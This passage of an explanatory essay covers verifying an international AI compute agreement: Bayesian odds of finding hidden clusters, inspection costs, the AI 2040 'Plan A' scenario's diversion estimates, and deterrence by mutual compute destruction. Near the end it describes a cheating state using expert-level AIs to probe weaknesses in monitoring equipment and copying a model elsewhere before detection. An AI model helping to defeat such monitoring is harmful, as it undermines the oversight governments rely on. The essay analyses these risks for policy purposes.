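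None of this stops an inspector from learning the size and location of a cluster, which could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, despite the same danger. The comparison is reasonable for large data centers, which satellites can often find anyway, but less convincing for a small cluster inside a secret laboratory.

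Military sites are a harder case because exempting them would leave an obvious place to hide a forbidden project. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement might have to cover very sensitive uses of AI, and they recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A military could then put its large clusters in separate buildings, where inspectors would see chips and cables but no weapons. Scher and Thiergart similarly favor gathering chips in fewer places. Armed forces might object that concentrating chips would make their computers easier to attack. A few chips inside a weapon are a different problem, and Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of work.

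The cost depends mostly on how much certainty governments want. The working draft on network taps sets a target of keeping the equipment below 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 percent. At $30,000 per chip, the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would cost $300 million, so the equipment would have to cost less than $30 million, and ideally less than $3 million. The 330 chips for re-running the training sample would alone cost about $10 million. The system might therefore meet the 10 percent target, but it would miss the 1 percent target unless inspectors re-ran less of the work or several sites shared a trusted cluster.

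Sensors would add to the cost of verification. Measuring every AI chip separately would require millions of devices worldwide, while measuring each server rack would require far fewer but produce larger errors. Even a few percent of the price of a billion-dollar site is a lot of money for a company, but it may be a small expense for two governments that would otherwise have to assume that the other was cheating.

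## How likely is detection when all the signs are combined?

A government looking for a hidden cluster could compare satellite images with chip records, ask its intelligence service for tips, and request an inspection wherever these pointed to the same place. Combining methods can greatly increase the chance of detection, but only if they fail for different reasons.

### When every search finds nothing

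Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has one hidden site. They look for it in satellite images, in chip records and through informants. Each search has a 70 percent chance of finding the site if it exists, and to keep things simple, none ever produces a false alarm. All three find nothing. If *p* is the initial chance that the site exists and *m* is the chance that all three searches would miss it, then:

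chance that the site exists anyway = *p* × *m* ÷ (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

If the searches are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the others, *m* is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, and the chance of a hidden site falls from 10 percent to 0.3 percent. If all three methods miss the same sites, *m* is 0.3 and the chance falls only to 3.2 percent, the same as with one search.

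The truth is probably somewhere in between. We can assume that some share of possible hidden sites would defeat all three methods, perhaps because they are underground, run by a small and loyal staff, and filled with chips the government made itself. We can also assume that the searches are independent for the other sites, and that each method still finds 70 percent of all sites.

| Share of sites that defeat every method | Chance that all three searches miss | Chance that a site exists anyway |
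|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 20.2% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 3.2% |

In the 20 percent case, more searches of the same kinds would hardly help, because almost all the remaining doubt is about sites that none of them can find. Analysts would learn more from a new kind of evidence that could reveal even a few of those sites.

Dependence also matters when searches flag a building. In the earlier example of 1,000 buildings, a building flagged by one method had less than a 2 percent chance of being the right one. If three methods with the same error rates flagged the same building and their errors were independent, the chance would be about 85 percent. If all three falsely flagged the same harmless buildings, it would still be less than 2 percent. A smelter, for example, could easily look like a training facility in both meter records and thermal images.

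### Why methods fail together

A single decision by the operator can defeat several detection methods at once. For example, keeping each site very small makes satellite images, meter records and equipment orders less revealing. Similarly, a government that controls its power company can probably also seal permits and censor newspapers.

Analysts can also share a mistaken assumption. Before 1991, most experts who studied Iraq expected centrifuges, so adding more experts who expected the same thing would not have revealed the calutrons.

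Some evidence only looks independent. For example, an analyst who has read an informant's report about a building may then find cooling equipment in a satellite image of it. The image is useful, but the analyst might have dismissed the same equipment on any other building. Two intelligence agencies may also have heard the same rumor from one source, in which case their agreement adds very little.

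But avoiding one detection method often increases exposure to another. Splitting a cluster among many small sites hides it from satellites but requires more chips and technicians. Digging a cavern hides the computers but brings in construction crews who may talk. The worst case, in which every method misses exactly the same sites, is therefore probably too pessimistic. Nobody can say how much too pessimistic it is, because there seem to be no published measurements of how often these methods miss the same sites.

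### A project that keeps growing

The chance of exposure also changes as a project develops. The insider model was based on the number of people who could talk at each stage, and the chance of detection from all the signs combined can also be estimated stage by stage.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a project's average risk of exposure is 0.05 a year during one year of planning, 0.4 a year during 18 months of construction, and 0.15 a year during two years of operation. Multiplying each rate by its duration and adding the results gives 0.65 by the end of construction, so the project has an exp(−0.65), or 52 percent, chance of still being secret when training begins. By the end of the second year of operation, that chance is 39 percent. Nearly four fifths of the total chance of detection comes before the chips start training, when detection is most useful.

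An operator that later doubles the size of the site has to repeat the riskiest stage. It could avoid this by not expanding, but it would fall further behind competitors that openly add chips.

Time helps investigators because evidence accumulates. An archived satellite image may seem unimportant until an informant mentions the place years later. But a project that has stayed undetected for five years is probably better hidden than most, so its future risk of detection is likely to be lower than the average new project's.

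### The AI 2040 estimates

One of the few public attempts to estimate the overall chance of detection comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported on the group's proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* calls this scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", and the group thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

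The delay depends on a deal between the United States and China. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario but is not a listed author, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through customer records, and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side could audit. A secret project would have to use chips that escaped this process.

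The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute. This is an 80 percent interval, so the group sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. They assume that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. They count the effort as a success if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if American officials strongly suspect one.

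In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The table uses that total to convert between shares and amounts.

| Figure | Share of world compute | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Assumed in the story of a secret project | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median estimate, before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
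| Alexander's figure | 1.5% | 3 million |

The median of 1.5 million is the group's estimate of what China could divert, and some projects of that size would be caught, whereas the 500,000 is an assumption for one branch of the story, in which China builds a secret cluster under a hydroelectric dam. Such a cluster would need 230 to 750 MW, which the dam could supply without a grid connection. Alexander's figure is slightly above the top of the group's interval, and he doesn't explain the difference.

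The smuggling record suggests that the interval may be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 was about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time, twice the high end of the AI 2040 interval. But those chips went to many buyers over several years, and no treaty gave anyone the right to look for them inside China. They would also be only about 0.3 percent of the 2029 stock, so smuggling would have to grow as fast as chip production to remain as important.

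The team acknowledges substantial uncertainty. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they have asked for more research on how to prevent, deter and detect such projects. The team's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he was fairly confident a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace, because about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare (summarized in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

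Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to the claim that this verification would work without trust. Each government would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever decides what counts as evidence. He also notes that, by the group's own account, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. These objections matter because the estimates that 0.1 to 1.4 percent might escape assume a search that works as planned. If the United States did the job badly, much more could escape.

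### What could a hidden project achieve?

A cluster of 500,000 H100e could exceed even the loosest limit discussed earlier, 10^27 FLOP. It is less clear whether that would change the balance of power, because in the scenario about half of the world's 200 million H100e are used for AI research and development, 200 times as many as the hidden project has.

Alexander reports the group's calculation that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that no one else can keep up. One reader doubted this because, in the scenario's version of an unrestricted race, the leading companies are only about a year from superintelligence when the pause begins. The group replied that progress depends heavily on compute and that a hidden project would have very little of it.

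A simple calculation shows how much that relationship matters. If research speed were proportional to compute, a project with one 200th of the compute would take 200 years to do one year's work. If speed varied with the square root of compute, it would take about 14 years. If a 200-fold cut in compute slowed research only fivefold, it would take five years. The group's model is more detailed but has the same problem, since nobody has observed how fast an isolated project would advance with so little compute.

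Algorithms could matter as much as chips. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three every year. After five years, 500,000 H100e could do what would have taken about 120 million at the start. If the open projects had improved as fast and also added chips, the hidden project would still be far behind them. But if some fixed level of ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, the hidden project would be dangerous once it reached that level, even if others had passed it first.

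*AI 2040* proposes to limit this danger by letting declared compute grow while heavily restricting new algorithms, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but can't copy chips. The restriction is hard to reconcile with the plan's requirement that companies publish their research. One critic also asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. He pointed out that 1.5 million H100e might match the raw processing power of more than a million human brains, if a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. That estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and the hardware is useless to a project that doesn't know how to program it. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a secret project with less than 1 percent of the world's chips must be harmless.

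Some people who broadly like the plan would restrict compute instead of algorithms, partly because compute limits are easier to enforce. A hidden project would face less competition under those limits. One of the scenario's authors argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage if declared projects kept advancing, but might give a large one if everyone else had shut down. After ten years of algorithmic progress, a secret project with a small cluster might be the only one close to automating AI research.

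The authors consider covert projects much more worrying if governments wait to begin the deal until AI systems have automated the programming in AI research, because a hidden project could then use those systems from the start.

A hidden project might also hardly matter, because the declared ones could go wrong first. A reader commenting on a copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi's collection of dozens of objections to the plan, argued that millions of AIs as capable as top human experts could not work for years without producing superintelligence. If that is right, inspectors searching for a secret cluster might miss the danger in the declared projects.

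### How much doubt should a government accept?

Even a very thorough search can miss a hidden site, so a government has to decide how much risk to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this question in 1963, when they could not agree whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year.

A hypothetical example shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections might have mattered. Suppose that seismologists recorded 20 events in a year that they could not confidently identify as earthquakes, and that inspectors visited some at random and always recognized a test. If one of the 20 was a secret test, three inspections would have a 15 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 35 percent chance. If five of the 20 were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 60 percent with three inspections and 92 percent with seven.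 A government worried about a single test would find either number of inspections inadequate, while one worried about a whole testing program might accept either.

Both sides of the American debate over a nuclear test ban used technical disputes to support their case. Daley gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a country sets off a bomb inside a large underground space to weaken the seismic signal. The method could work, but it would have required suitable rock, a lot of excavation and a way to contain the explosion. Opponents of a ban stressed how easy it might be, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Drawing on political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of these arguments, Daley expects the same kind of dispute over AI, with some objections exposing real flaws and others serving mainly to block an agreement.

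A government can at least make its standard explicit. Suppose that staying in an agreement while the other side cheats would cost it *L*, and that leaving when the other side was honest would cost it *K*. If those are the only costs, it should stay as long as:

chance of cheating < *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*)

If undetected cheating would be 20 times as bad as a needless withdrawal, the government should stay in the agreement as long as the chance of a hidden site is below just under 5 percent. In the example with three failed searches, the remaining chance was 0.3 percent if the searches were independent and 3.2 percent if they all missed the same sites, so the government should stay either way. If it had started with a 30 percent suspicion, those figures would be 1.1 and 11 percent, and the decision would depend on how often the searches miss the same sites, which nobody has measured.

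The consequences are also uncertain, and they depend on what a hidden project could achieve. A government that thinks a project with 500,000 hidden H100e would need 14 years to become dangerous can tolerate more doubt than one that thinks five years would be enough. The first government could also ask for more inspections before deciding to leave.

Daley warns that asking for more access can backfire. A country that fears espionage will restrict access, which leaves more doubt, and politicians in the other country can use that doubt to demand more access. He suggests that experts from both sides test verification methods together before either government commits to a position. They would agree on assumptions about how a cheater might behave and publish the range of uncertainty. An international group of seismologists did something similar for nuclear testing, but it took two decades. AI governance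 would need much shorter rounds of testing, because chips and algorithms would change long before a 20-year study ended.

### Does deterrence work if nobody can see the project?

A government might tolerate more doubt about detection if it could make cheating too dangerous to try. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter one another from racing toward dominant AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The threat works only if they notice such a project in time and know where to strike.

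The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, which Zvi calls a version of this. Each country would place its newest data centers where the other could destroy them, so a country that broke the deal would lose most of its computing capacity. The injured country wouldn't need to find the secret cluster, because it could retaliate against the declared data centers, but it would still need to be confident that the cluster existed.

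In a comment below the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author argues that this confidence would be hard to get. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles after launch, and both sides know it can. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would be more like a disputed judgment by a panel of experts. The author adds that a country might use the threat for unrelated reasons. For example, if the Chinese economy depended less on AI chips than the American one, China might gain from destroying everyone's chips.

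One of the scenario's authors replied to the essay's complaint that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. He argued that even a loose arrangement, with open research and the threat of destruction, would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose better rules. That may be a fair defense of the plan as a whole, but he wrote it before the critic raised the comparison with radar, and it doesn't explain how leaders would recognize a violation clearly enough to act on it.

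Declared data centers would be easier to judge because the other side would know at once if a country switched off the monitoring equipment. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that even this might be too slow once AI could do most AI research. Plan A would leave the world with a large stock of chips that companies could quickly turn to forbidden research. If detection took several days, an intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheater might have copied its model elsewhere before losing the data center. The cheater could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought proposes giving all AI systems safeguards against helping with this.

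A hidden cluster would also become much more valuable if the threat were carried out. Suppose the two countries destroyed 99 percent of the world's 200 million H100e. A secret cluster of 500,000 would go from 0.25 percent of the world's AI compute to a quarter of what was left. A country with such a cluster might therefore fear mutual destruction less than its rival, and the rival would have reason to hesitate before retaliating if it suspected the cluster existed.
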